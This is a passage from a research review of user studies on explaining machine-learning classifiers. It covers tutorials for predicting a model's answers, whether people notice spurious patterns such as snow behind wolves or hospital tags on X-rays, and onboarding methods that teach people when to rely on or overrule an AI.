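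People who had taken a tutorial were more accurate than untrained people with all three kinds of explanation (overall effect, p = 1.5 × 10⁻⁷). Part of the gain may have come from practice in reading the highlights, which the untrained groups first saw during the test. No group studied random examples, so the experiment can't show whether the selection rule contributed.

The kind of explanation accounted for 13 per cent of the variation in people's accuracy, and the tutorial for about 5 per cent. People did best with the linear classifier's explanations and worst with BERT's attention weights, even though BERT was the more accurate model, at 90.9 per cent. Attention weights are never negative, so their highlights had to be unsigned, and unsigned highlights had already proved unhelpful in the second experiment. The missing signs can't explain why people also did better with the linear classifier's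 explanations than with LIME's, which had signed highlights.

One likely reason is that what a person learns about a word from one review applies to the next with a linear classifier, but not necessarily with BERT. Another possible reason is that a linear classifier's weights describe it exactly, while LIME approximates BERT.

Baer and colleagues tested how much such inaccuracies matter by shifting their heat maps partly away from the stretch of the curve that decided the answer. People predicted correctly 69.0 per cent of the time with fully accurate heat maps, and 62.5, 54.4 and 52.5 per cent of the time when the heat maps covered 85, 70 and 55 per cent of the right stretch. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so people had learned almost nothing at 70 per cent overlap. The comparison between 100 and 85 per cent overlap was inconclusive, because accuracy could have dropped by anywhere from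 nothing to about 15 percentage points.

The curves were artificial and people had no prior knowledge to rely on, so these thresholds may not apply to hotel reviews. The results are still a reason to check the attributions before putting effort into choosing examples.

### Presenting the examples

Because of the interviews, Lai and colleagues changed how they presented each example. In the experiments, people first decided whether a review was fake, then saw the true label, the classifier's answer and the highlighted words for at least ten seconds. Answering first makes people pay attention to the review and shows them when they are wrong. But everyone who studied examples did so in this order, so its benefit is untested.

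The researchers also added questions to check that people understood the task, because some of the students had assumed that an AI wrote the fake reviews. One had skipped the instructions and was halfway through before asking. People who made this mistake would look for the wrong signs.

Written guidelines partly make up for what highlights lack, because they describe a general habit and not just a word. All eight students who had guidelines remembered and used a couple of them. The four who had only guidelines said there were too many to memorise and wanted to keep them in view. In the second experiment, however, being able to reread the guidelines made no significant difference when people already had signed highlights and the classifier's answer. Guidelines may be more useful to people without highlights. Nobody has yet compared guidelines that stay in view with guidelines that people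 have to remember.

The students' most consistent complaint was that nothing explained why a word counted as evidence. Lai and colleagues therefore suggest prompting people to propose a reason and letting them test it, for instance by deleting a word and seeing whether the classifier's answer changes. This would show whether the classifier uses the word, but not whether the proposed reason is true.

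### Learning to predict the model

People may learn what a model does without becoming better at its task. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) measured whether explanations help people predict a model's answers. They trained neural networks to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative, and people as earning more or less than $50,000 a year. Thirty-two undergraduates with some background in computer science or statistics completed 39 tests and gave 2,166 answers.

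In one kind of test, the students studied 16 examples with the true labels and the model's answers, then predicted the model's answers to new cases. They then studied the same 16 examples with explanations and predicted the same new cases again. Any improvement reflected what the explanations added, plus any benefit of a second look. In the other kind, the students saw an input with the model's answer and predicted how the model would classify an edited version, first without an explanation of the original answer and then with one. The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing the true label would not work.

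They compared five kinds of explanation, including LIME, prototypes and a combination of several methods. Only two results were statistically significant. LIME raised accuracy on the income data by 11.3 percentage points, and prototypes raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points, each with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about ±9 points. On film reviews, LIME raised accuracy by only 1 point. Prototypes didn't help when people had to remember them and apply them to new cases (estimated effect −2.6 points).

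Even the two positive results are uncertain. Hase and Bansal made 20 comparisons, and about one would be expected to be significant by chance alone. The confidence intervals were also wide enough that most of the other explanations could have had a sizeable effect. The researchers did not use submodular pick or a similar rule to choose the 16 examples, so their results concern the explanations, not how the examples were chosen.

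Some students found it difficult to remember what they had learned, because they could not look back at the examples while making predictions. A comparison with a program also suggests that people did not use all the information they had. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) trained a program to predict a model's answers from 16 examples without explanations, and it was right 82.3 per cent of the time. The students had averaged 70.7 per cent on the income data before they saw any explanations. With LIME, the program was right 94.2 per cent of the time and people 81.9 per cent, but the program also received an explanation of each new case, which people in the first kind of test did not.

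### Ratings of a tutorial are a poor measure of learning

In the first hotel-review experiment, 73.8 per cent of the people who took a tutorial called it useful. The figure rose to 90 per cent for the combination of guidelines and examples, even though this combination had not raised accuracy significantly. People rated random examples significantly lower than this combination and lower than guidelines alone, although random examples had produced one of the two significant gains in accuracy. A designer would therefore have had no good reason to expect a higher-rated tutorial to improve accuracy more.

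Ratings also seem to depend on what happens after the tutorial. The first and third experiments used the same spaced-repetition tutorial for the linear classifier, but people in the third also had highlights during the task. They found the tutorial more useful than people in the first had, and 85 per cent of them called it useful.

Hase and Bansal asked people to rate, on a seven-point scale, how well each explanation showed why the model gave its answer. The ratings did not predict whether people later answered correctly. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. The combined explanations were among the highest rated for both datasets but did not clearly improve accuracy on either.

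In the experiment with curves, 59 per cent of people with fully accurate heat maps agreed that they understood how the AI worked. Of the people with the least accurate heat maps, 37 per cent also agreed, although this group's predictions were barely better than guesses. Baer and colleagues found that people's ratings of their understanding correlated with the accuracy of their predictions only when the heat maps were fully accurate, and even then mainly among people who predicted well. Ratings are therefore least informative about people who wrongly think they understand, who are the people a designer most needs to identify.

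Examples may receive worse ratings because they reveal a model's weaknesses. Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019), in *The Effects of Example-Based Explanations in a Machine Learning Interface*, studied 1,150 users of QuickDraw, a website where people draw an object and a neural network tries to recognise it. When the network failed, some users saw typical training drawings of the object they had meant to draw. These users felt they understood the system better and thought it more capable. Similar-looking drawings from other categories did not always improve users' opinions of the system, possibly because they sometimes exposed its limitations, which would help someone looking for flaws. The study measured users' opinions of the network, not their ability to predict what it would do.

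### Examples shown with each decision

People don't have to remember examples that appear beside the case they are judging. *How Do Visual Explanations Foster End Users’ Appropriate Trust in Machine Learning?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2020) tested such examples with 33 people and a linear classifier that identified ten kinds of leaf with 71 per cent accuracy. For each new leaf, a program selected similar training leaves of the predicted kind and nearby leaves of other kinds. The researchers measured appropriate trust, which means following the classifier when it is right and not when it is wrong.

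People who had the classifier's recommendation and the examples made much better decisions than people alone or the classifier alone. The format of the examples had a strong effect. Some people saw photographs of the leaves, while others saw charts of the 14 measurements the classifier used, such as elongation. Yang and colleagues warn that hard-to-read examples may lead people to trust the classifier when they shouldn't.

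The leaf task is unusually well suited to examples. Most people can't name a leaf's species, but they can see whether two leaves look alike, so they can check the classifier's answer. By contrast, two hotel reviews may share every cue the classifier uses without seeming similar to a reader.

A study of ten clinicians was less encouraging. They estimated the age of a fetus from ultrasound images, first alone, then with a model's predictions, and finally with explanations based on prototypes as well. *Deep Prototype Learning* (Le, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of prototype methods in medical imaging, reports that the predictions cut the average error from 23.5 to 15.7 days. The explanations made the clinicians more confident but brought no significant further improvement, and some clinicians did worse with them.

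Such tests are rare. Le and colleagues examined 101 papers in detail, most of which proposed new methods. Of these, 26 offered explanations based on whole cases or parts of images, but only two of the 26 tested the explanations on people. One was the study of ten clinicians, and the other had two participants, a medical student and a non-expert.

### Whether the choice of examples matters

The hotel-review experiments might seem to show that a designer may as well pick examples at random. They are too small to support that conclusion. Suppose that everyone who takes a tutorial has a 60 per cent chance of judging each review correctly. Scores on 20 reviews then have a standard deviation of

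√(0.6 × 0.4 / 20) = 0.11, or 11 percentage points

The difference between the averages of two groups of 80 has a standard error of 11 × √(2/80), or about 1.7 points. The true difference must be nearly 5 points, about 2.8 times the standard error, to give an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Comparing six groups requires a stricter standard, which raises this to more than 6 points. People also differ in skill, which makes real differences even harder to detect.

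Tutorials raised people's accuracy on this task by perhaps 5 points, from the unaided level that Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni put at around 55 per cent. A better selection rule could have increased that gain by 2 points, or nearly half, and the experiment would probably not have detected the improvement. Detecting a 2-point difference between just two tutorials would take about 470 people in each group.

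To show that two tutorials are equally good, researchers need to test whether the data rule out a difference large enough to matter. Baer and colleagues ran such a test alongside each of their ordinary comparisons. Reducing overlap from 70 to 55 per cent didn't significantly lower people's accuracy, and the additional test ruled out a drop of 10 points or more. Lai and colleagues reported no such test for their selection rules, and a margin of 10 points would be far too wide for tutorials that raise accuracy by only 5.

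The task also left little room for a selection rule to help. If a word is important in 30 per cent of reviews, ten random reviews will include it 97 per cent of the time, so people who studied random examples had probably seen the most useful words. A rule that maximises coverage mostly adds less common words. A word that is important in 2 per cent of reviews would appear, on average, in fewer than one of the 20 reviews each person judged, and the person would still have to remember it.

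Choosing examples has sometimes made a larger difference when people could see the relevant features, as in Mac Aodha and colleagues' teaching experiment with retinal scans. Lai and colleagues suggest that detecting deception may be too hard for people to learn from a short tutorial.

The test set is the most serious limitation for spurious patterns. The researchers divided the 1,600 reviews at random, so people studied and judged reviews of the same Chicago hotels. In that test, "chicago" is a reliable sign of a fake. Someone who accepted the pattern without question would therefore score higher than someone who rightly suspected that it was specific to these reviews. A tutorial full of conflict cases could look worse than random examples because it had taught people to be cautious. Lai and colleagues note that understanding a model's patterns, and especially spotting spurious ones, should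 help more when the test data differ from the training data.

A fairer test would use the reviews from other cities that Qu, Guo and Wang used to test classifiers. Researchers could teach one group with random Chicago reviews and another with a set that includes genuine reviews mentioning Chicago, then have both groups judge reviews from Chicago and from elsewhere. If the second set works, the group taught with it should do better mainly on reviews from the other cities.

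## Whether people notice a spurious pattern they are shown

To notice a spurious pattern, a person has to see what the classifier relies on and realise that it is a poor reason for the label. Someone can learn from ten hotel reviews that "chicago" goes with "deceptive" without suspecting that the pattern is peculiar to Chicago. Results vary on how often people notice such patterns. In one of the earliest experiments, almost everyone found the flaw, but in later ones many people were unsure about flawed classifiers or saw nothing wrong with them.

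### Choosing between two newsgroup classifiers

Ribeiro and colleagues asked people to choose between two classifiers that sorted texts into "Christianity" and "Atheism". One was the newsgroup classifier that relied on words such as "Posting". The other was the same kind of classifier, trained after the researchers removed many words that would not help classify other texts. To test both classifiers on other texts, they collected 819 web pages on each subject.

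| Training data | Accuracy on held-out newsgroup messages | Accuracy on web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original messages | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned messages | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Someone who went by held-out accuracy would pick the classifier that did only slightly better than guessing on the web pages.

The participants were Mechanical Turk workers with a basic knowledge of religion. Each saw six messages and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world. Each message appeared with up to six important words for each classifier, side by side. The words came either from LIME or from a simpler method that deletes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The messages came either from a random draw or from submodular pick, which alternated between the two classifiers' explanations. A hundred people judged each combination of word method and message selection.

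People did well with all four combinations, but better with LIME than with the simpler method, and much better with submodular pick than with random messages. The hotel-review tutorials had shown no such advantage. One possible reason is that people saw only six messages. About 23 per cent of random sets of six would not contain the word "Posting", although they might contain other telling words. People also didn't have to learn or remember anything, because words like "Posting" are obviously irrelevant.

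The task was easier than finding a flaw unprompted. People knew they had to choose between two classifiers, and they could compare the explanations. A developer often has only one classifier and no hint that anything is wrong with it. Ribeiro and colleagues mention an earlier study in which people looked at many of a newsgroup classifier's mistakes and still didn't notice the serious problems in the data. This suggests the highlighted words mattered, but the researchers' own test had no group that saw the messages without highlights.

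### Wolves in the snow

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier for a second test. They picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier then predicted "wolf" for any of 60 further photographs that had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" for the rest.

Twenty-seven graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier was right on eight and wrong on the two conflict cases, a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it told huskies from wolves. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three evaluators read the answers and decided by majority whether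 each student had mentioned the snow or the background.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Named snow as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

The change is too large to explain by chance, but the design made success likely. The classifier had a single planted flaw, and snow is easy to see. Two of the ten photographs were conflict cases, far more than a random sample would usually contain, and 12 students named the snow from the photographs alone, though they suggested other patterns too. The students also knew what a spurious correlation was. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so part of the change may come from the second look and the repeated questions. No one judged a sound classifier either, so the drop in trust might partly reflect a general wariness of heat maps.

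Recognising the pattern didn't always stop students from trusting the classifier. After the explanations, three students still trusted it but only two failed to name the snow, so at least one of the three had named the snow.

### Dogs on matching backgrounds

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020), 54 people acted as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. More than 80 per cent reported some experience with machine learning. The participants saw photographs of dogs, a classifier's answers and heat maps, and rated from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely") whether they would recommend the classifier for sale. One classifier was sound, but the researchers had trained another on photographs in which every breed had its own background, such as a canyon for beagles and snow for Great Pyrenees.

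The heat maps came from three methods that measure how strongly the classifier's output responds to each pixel. The table shows the average ratings.

| Heat-map method | Sound classifier | Classifier trained on matching backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 3.88 | 2.35 |
| SmoothGrad | 3.77 | 1.98 |
| Integrated Gradients | 2.81 | 3.05 |

With the first two methods, people clearly preferred the sound classifier, but with Integrated Gradients they rated the flawed one slightly higher. For all three methods, most people said the flawed classifier's heat maps did not highlight what they had expected, yet some of them still recommended that classifier.

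People rejected a classifier trained on random labels much more firmly, giving it median ratings of 1, 2 and 1. They said this was mainly because its answers were wrong. The researchers tested the flawed classifier on photographs with the matching backgrounds, so its answers were probably mostly right and people saw few or no conflict cases. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people judge a classifier more by its predictions than by its heat maps. They add that this may be because people can recognise dog breeds, and that people might behave differently in a task they know nothing about.

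### Signals that people don't know about

In the husky test, anyone who looked for the flaw had a good chance of finding it. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the harder case in which nobody knows what the flaw is. They added three kinds of signal to hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs: a hospital tag, vertical stripes and a blurred background. Each signal appeared with only one label. In the hand X-rays, for example, the tag appeared only on images of children who had not reached puberty.

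To confirm that a classifier relied on a signal, they added it to images that the classifier had not assigned to the associated label j, and calculated

spurious score = P(the answer is j after adding the signal, given that it was not j before)

They called a classifier spurious if this score was above 0.85, and normal if it was below 0.1 for every signal and every label. They then compared heat maps using a measure of visual similarity. On this measure, two random images score close to 0, a score of 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, and a score above 0.75 is high. The table gives the results for hand X-rays with the same three heat-map methods as the 2020 study.

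| Measure | Heat maps compared | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection of a known signal | The spurious classifier's, on images with the signal, and an ideal map that marks only the signal | 0.65–0.67 | 0.19–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | The spurious and normal classifiers', on images without the signal | 0.35–0.39 | 0.24–0.29 |
| False alarm | The spurious and normal classifiers', on images with the signal | 0.51–0.55 | 0.47–0.49 |

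A high score is good only on the first measure. If the heat maps look alike on images without the signal, a person who has only such images gets no warning. If they look alike on images with the signal, the person may suspect a sound classifier.

The heat maps marked the tag fairly well but hardly showed the blur, even on blurred images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the second measure that the methods give no warning of an unknown signal. But they class similarities of 0.35 to 0.39 as weak on their own scale, so the heat maps did differ. In practice, though, a developer has no normal classifier to compare with, and an unusual heat map of an untagged hand does not suggest that a tag is the cause.

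False alarms are a serious weakness of heat maps. For dog photographs, the Gradient method's maps resembled the ideal map of the tag more for the normal classifier (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A highlighted tag is therefore only a reason to test whether the classifier uses it.

The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. In TCAV, a person supplies pictures of a concept, such as hospital tags, and the method measures how strongly a label's score depends on that concept. TCAV exposed the tag and the stripes, but not the blur, and gave fewer false alarms. When tested with only ordinary concepts, such as the wrist, the spurious and normal classifiers looked the same. Influence functions returned more training images containing the spurious signal if the test image also contained it, so the user first had to choose a test image with the signal.

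#### What 200 people made of the explanations

In the accompanying user study, 200 people rated classifiers of dog breeds on the same five-point scale. About half of the participants had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned one randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals and gave the other no warning. The table shows the median ratings.

| What people saw | Normal, no warning | Spurious, no warning | Normal, warning | Spurious, warning |
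|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the spurious classifier. The explanations made people more doubtful of it, since the median rating was 3 with each type of explanation and 4 with predictions alone. But people who saw influential training images also gave the normal classifier a 3, so these images didn't help them tell the two apart. With a warning, only people who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious classifier.

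*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) responds that some explanations may be effective for unknown signals after all, and proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation reveal such signals. But an explanation that reveals a signal helps only if the person looking at it notices the signal and objects to it.

### Learning to predict a biased classifier

Heat maps helped people much more in an experiment with 1,150 Mechanical Turk participants, reported in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021). In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with a classifier's answers, then predicted its answers to seven new photographs shown without heat maps. They could look back at the photographs they had studied. One group saw no heat maps while studying, six saw heat maps from different attribution methods, and a control group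 saw maps of visually striking areas that had nothing to do with the classifier.

The first task used a classifier that relied on the background to tell huskies from wolves. The second used two families of leaves that laypeople can't easily tell apart, and the third used two species of fox that a standard image classifier often confuses. The table shows how often people predicted the classifier's answers in the last round.

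| Task | No heat maps | Control maps | Six attribution methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves | 62.9% | 61.4% | 67.9–84.1% |
| Leaves | 78.6% | 80.2% | 79.5–86.3% |
| Foxes | 58.8% | 48.5% | 54.1–62.6% |

Over the three rounds, three of the six methods were significantly better than no heat maps for huskies and wolves, and three were significantly better for leaves, but only SmoothGrad was in both groups. No method was significantly better for foxes. The plain gradient method was among the weakest for huskies and wolves but among the best for leaves. The control maps did not help on any task, so the gains came from the information the heat maps gave about the classifier, not from having something extra to look at.

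Colin and colleagues suggest that heat maps show which parts of an image a classifier relies on, but not what about those parts matters. This is enough if the classifier relies on the snow, but if it relies on a fox's ears, a person still doesn't know whether their shape, size or colour matters. In support of this, heat maps helped less when the areas they highlighted looked alike in both classes. The evidence comes from only three tasks, which also differed in other ways.

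The husky result confirms that people without training in machine learning can pick up a background pattern from a few examples. Half of the photographs they studied showed the classifier making a mistake, an even larger share than in Ribeiro and colleagues' test. The experiment measured fidelity, so it can't show how many people thought relying on the background was wrong.

### Practitioners looking for bugs

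Practitioners usually have to decide which images to look at. Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022), in *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, observed 18 machine-learning practitioners for an hour each as they investigated a classifier of ten bird species. The researchers had planted several flaws. For example, all the training photographs of Gila woodpeckers contained a cactus, and no other training photographs did. The classifier also recognised hooded mergansers by the water around them and monk parakeets by the colour green.

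The participants had heat maps, statistics on how often the classifier used features such as "cactus", a search tool, notes on what each species looks like, and a table of which species the classifier confused with which. Two thirds of them identified bugs. They found 3.5 on average, with a suitable fix for each, and the most successful found seven.

Participants mostly started from the classifier's mistakes. Unless the researchers prompted them, they didn't consider that a flaw could also lead to a correct answer, such as recognising a merganser by the water, although some found such a flaw by accident while comparing correct and incorrect cases. Some even assumed that whatever the heat maps marked in a correctly labelled photograph must be a good feature, whereas finding spurious patterns requires questioning those features too.

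Participants also found patterns that weren't there. One decided after a few images that the classifier relied too much on colour in general. This participant then looked at more species and took them as confirmation. Others settled on a wrong explanation without checking it on more images. Only two of the 18 asked how the heat maps had been computed.

The statistics made some flaws easier to spot. Five participants picked out suspicious features, such as water and cactus, from the list without going through the photographs. They only had to judge whether each feature was a sensible reason for the label. *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts* (Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes, 2026) applies the same approach to sound. Its program isolates the segments that explain a classifier's decisions, has audio-language models describe them, and uses a language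 model to extract recurring concepts for a person to check.

### Faces sorted by race

People can miss a spurious pattern even when it is visible in every example. *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (2025) reports three online experiments in which 769 people evaluated a system meant to recognise emotions. In one version, all the happy faces in the training data were white and all the unhappy ones were Black. The researchers asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

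According to Penn State's article on the study, *Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, most participants noticed no bias in the training pictures. They generally began to notice it when the system made biased errors, such as misreading Black people's expressions but reading white people's correctly. Black participants were more likely to perceive bias, particularly when all the unhappy faces were Black.

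The question was about unequal treatment, which is not quite the same as noticing the pattern. Some participants may have seen that the happy faces were white without realising that the system would learn to use race. This makes little difference to a designer, because a person who sees the pattern but doesn't expect it to cause errors has no reason to object to it.

Other recent user studies tested different things. In *DEXTER* (2025), 100 people judged whether artificial images matched the areas an image classifier attends to, which tests the explanation, not whether people notice a flaw. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked spurious concepts in six sessions, so they knew from the start to look for them.

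### Why the results differ

The studies differ in several ways at once, so comparing any two of them cannot isolate a single cause. But some conditions recur in the successful studies.

Mistakes attracted attention in nearly every study. Almost half of the students named the snow after seeing only two conflict cases, the practitioners began with the classifier's errors, and the people who saw the sorted faces were mostly untroubled until the system got some wrong. With the newsgroup data, however, people looked at many mistakes without seeing the problem, probably because a word in a message header is harder to spot than a snowy background. Conflict cases and attributions therefore work best together, since attributions show people where to look once a conflict case has shown that something is wrong.

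The explanation also has to be able to display the pattern. A heat map can highlight snow or a hospital tag because each occupies a definite area of the image, but blur does not stand out in a heat map. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a classifier that labels photographs "retro" because they are sepia-toned, a pattern that no selection of image patches could explain.

Knowing what to look for seems to help less than one might expect. Only the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues randomly assigned who was warned, and the warning led people to reject the spurious classifier with just one of the three explanations. Smaller hints, such as the wording of the task, may matter too. The students in the husky test had to say how the classifier told the animals apart, which prompts people to look for a feature, whereas the quality testers had to give an overall rating.

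Training in machine learning is neither necessary nor sufficient for noticing a spurious pattern. Crowd workers learned to predict the husky classifier, while many of the quality testers were still unsure despite their experience. Practitioners new to computer vision found fewer bugs, but three of the most experienced found fewer than two because they didn't want to examine the classifier's features. Knowing the subject may help more. Several participants struggled to interpret the heat maps because they didn't know the birds, and the notes on each species helped them work out which features the classifier should have used.

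A test of whether a set of examples exposes a spurious pattern should include a sound classifier, because otherwise a person who distrusts everything gets a perfect score. In the husky test, 24 of the 27 students, or 89 per cent, distrusted the bad classifier after seeing the explanations. Suppose that half of them would have distrusted a sound one too, and that one classifier in five is bad. Distrust would then be justified only

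(0.2 × 0.89) / (0.2 × 0.89 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 31 per cent of the time

The designer should also ask people to name the feature they object to, without suggesting one, including in some cases that the classifier gets right.

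## Teaching people when to overrule the model

Someone who knows that a classifier relies on snow to recognize wolves may still not know when to overrule it. The classifier can be right when it relies on snow, since many photographs with snow do show wolves. A tutorial can teach people which answers to accept and which to replace with their own judgement, using examples of where the model does better than they would and where it does worse. The tutorial doesn't change the model, so it suits people who can't retrain it, such as a doctor using a hospital's software. It applies to errors from any cause, including spurious patterns.

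### A learner who generalises from similar cases

*Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2021) uses machine teaching to choose examples that show people when to rely on a classifier and when to overrule it. The simulated learner starts with a prior, a habit from before the tutorial, such as relying on the model whenever they doubt their own answer. Each teaching example adds a lesson, "rely" or "overrule", which applies to every case whose similarity to the example exceeds a threshold. This threshold sets the lesson's radius.

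When a new case falls outside every lesson's radius, the learner follows the prior. Otherwise, the learner takes a vote among the lessons that apply, weighting each by the similarity between its example and the new case. Suppose a case has a similarity of 0.9 to a "rely" example and of 0.6 and 0.5 to two "overrule" examples. If all three lessons apply, "overrule" wins 1.1 to 0.9. If the case is outside the radius of the lesson with similarity 0.5, "rely" wins 0.9 to 0.6.

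Overruling the model on a given case is the best choice only if the person's expected loss (for instance, their chance of being wrong) is lower than the model's. The designer therefore needs labelled cases that the model did not see in training, and an estimate of how well people do on them.

A greedy search then picks an example and its radius together, choosing the pair that most reduces the learner's expected errors. Suppose a learner always relies on a model that gets all 60 football questions and all 80 chemistry questions wrong. If the learner can answer 70 per cent of the football questions and 40 per cent of the chemistry questions without the model, a lesson on football prevents 42 errors and one on chemistry prevents 32. The search therefore starts with football, even though the model makes more errors in chemistry.

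A wide radius prevents more errors but may include cases where the lesson is wrong. The search therefore requires a minimum share of the cases within the radius to have the same best choice. If that share is 100 per cent, the reduction in errors is submodular, so the greedy search has the same 63 per cent guarantee as submodular pick. This guarantee also assumes that people apply each lesson to every case within its radius and to no others.

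To convey the region's radius, the tutorial shows the least similar example still inside the region and an example just outside it for which the best choice is the opposite. In each lesson, the person first answers the question, then sees the correct answer, the model's answer and the recommended choice. Next, they see the two contrasting examples and the words that matter most in the region. Finally, they write a rule in which they describe the region and state whether to trust the model there.

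In a simulation with small photographs of ten kinds of object, the learner was always right about six kinds and guessed on the other four. Four teaching examples raised accuracy from 91.0 to 96.3 per cent, close to the 97.9 per cent that perfect choices would give. In a second simulation, the gap to perfect choices after 30 examples was 6.4 points when the search used both the learner's prior and information about where the learner was accurate. Without the prior, the gap was 6.9 points, and without the information about accuracy it was 13.5 points.

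### The question-answering experiment

Mozannar and colleagues tested the method on 150 Mechanical Turk workers in three groups of 50. For each question about a Wikipedia passage, workers could write an answer or press a button to let an AI answer.

The researchers simulated the AI so that they would know exactly where it failed. They sorted the questions into 11 topics, such as music, politics and soccer, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others. One group of people studied nine examples chosen by the new method, and another studied 18 examples chosen and explained with LIME. Both groups then answered 15 new questions without seeing the AI's answers, though they could reread the rules they had written. A third group had no lessons but could see the AI's answer to each test question before deciding whether to use it.

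The scores are F1 scores, which here measure how far the words of an answer overlap with those of the correct one.

| Questions | No lessons, AI's answer visible | LIME examples | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57.6 | 52.9 | 58.2 |
| Those people answered themselves | 57.6 | 56.9 | 67.6 |
| Those people left to the AI | 57.8 | 48.1 | 50.7 |

People who took the new lessons did better than either other group on the questions they chose to answer themselves. They did no better overall than the group without lessons, although that group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. They were also poor at choosing which questions to leave to the AI. Leaving questions to it at random would have scored 46.7, and leaving only those on topics it had mastered would have scored 100.

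The written rules help explain this. Only 25 of the 50 people correctly identified the topics on which the AI was good or bad. Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, such as "AI is good at people" when the topic was musicians. The remaining 11 wrote something irrelevant. In the LIME group, 14 of 50 drew the right lessons.

People who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 overall, and the others who took the same lessons scored 53.5. The rules may not have caused the difference, because more careful people may both write better rules and answer more questions correctly. Even those with accurate rules scored only 53.4 on the questions they left to the AI, so they often didn't follow their own rules.

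The experiment also ran the search without information about the participants' priors or skills, which the full method uses, so the nine examples reflected where the AI was wrong and not where people could do better. With a real model, fewer than half of people may find the pattern, because real models seldom fail on whole topics while answering every question on others correctly.

### Describing the regions in words

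Half of the participants had misdescribed the regions, so the next version of the method, IntegrAI, wrote the descriptions for them (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*). It starts with data on how accurate people are alone and when they choose to use the AI before any training. It then searches for regions where a simple rule, "use the AI" or "ignore it", would reduce errors compared with what people already do. Limits on a region's size keep it from being too small to matter or too large to describe.

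A language model drafts a description from 15 examples inside the region and 5 outside it. The program then finds the outside example that best fits the draft and the inside example that fits it worst, and the language model revises the description to account for both. For one set of road photographs, the first draft mentioned a highway at night in various weather. It left out that the road was empty, because captions mention the cars in a picture but not their absence. After the program added a busy city street as a counterexample, the description included the lack of traffic.

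In each lesson, people judge one example from the region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see the region's description, the recommended choice, the accuracy of people and of the AI there, and a gallery of more examples. Afterwards they repeat the lessons they answered wrong.

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks with about 50 people per group. In one, people decided whether a blurred photograph of a road contained a traffic light. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with answers and one-sentence explanations from the language model GPT-3.5. Everyone who worked with the AI first read a summary of its overall accuracy. Some of them also saw IntegrAI's recommendation beside each new case.

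| Condition | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with the AI | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with the AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with the AI, after lessons and with recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with the AI and recommendations, no lessons | 81.4% | 69.8% |

The lessons raised accuracy on traffic lights by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.042 after correction for multiple comparisons). A simpler tutorial used regions from the slice discovery program Domino and had people practise with feedback, but gave them no descriptions. Their accuracy was 80.4 per cent, not significantly higher than with no lessons. The two tutorials differed by 2.2 points, with a standard error of about 1.9, so the experiment doesn't establish that the descriptions or IntegrAI's regions were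 better than practice alone.

On exam questions, the lessons had no measurable effect. The difference was −0.6 points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from roughly −5 to +4, so a moderate gain is possible, but there is no evidence of one. Recommendations without lessons seemed to do harm, though this result was not significant after correction. They also added about six seconds per question. Mozannar and colleagues suspect that the lessons failed because the AI was 20 points more accurate than people working alone, and because GPT-3.5's explanations often included a statement that it couldn't answer, which already warned people.

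### Do lessons about errors make people distrust everything?

A tutorial that dwells on failures could lead people to ignore a good model. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 people ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. People then bid to use the tool on new tasks that paid 50 cents for a success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one error to 24 after three and 21 after five. Bids did not differ significantly by whether the errors were on the simplest or the most complex diagrams.

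Descriptions that confine an AI's errors to a known group of cases can lead people to rely on it more for other cases. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023), people were more accurate when told how an AI behaved on particular groups of cases. Part of the gain came from overruling the AI's systematic failures, though this effect varied a lot between groups. The rest came from relying on the AI more often for cases that no description covered.

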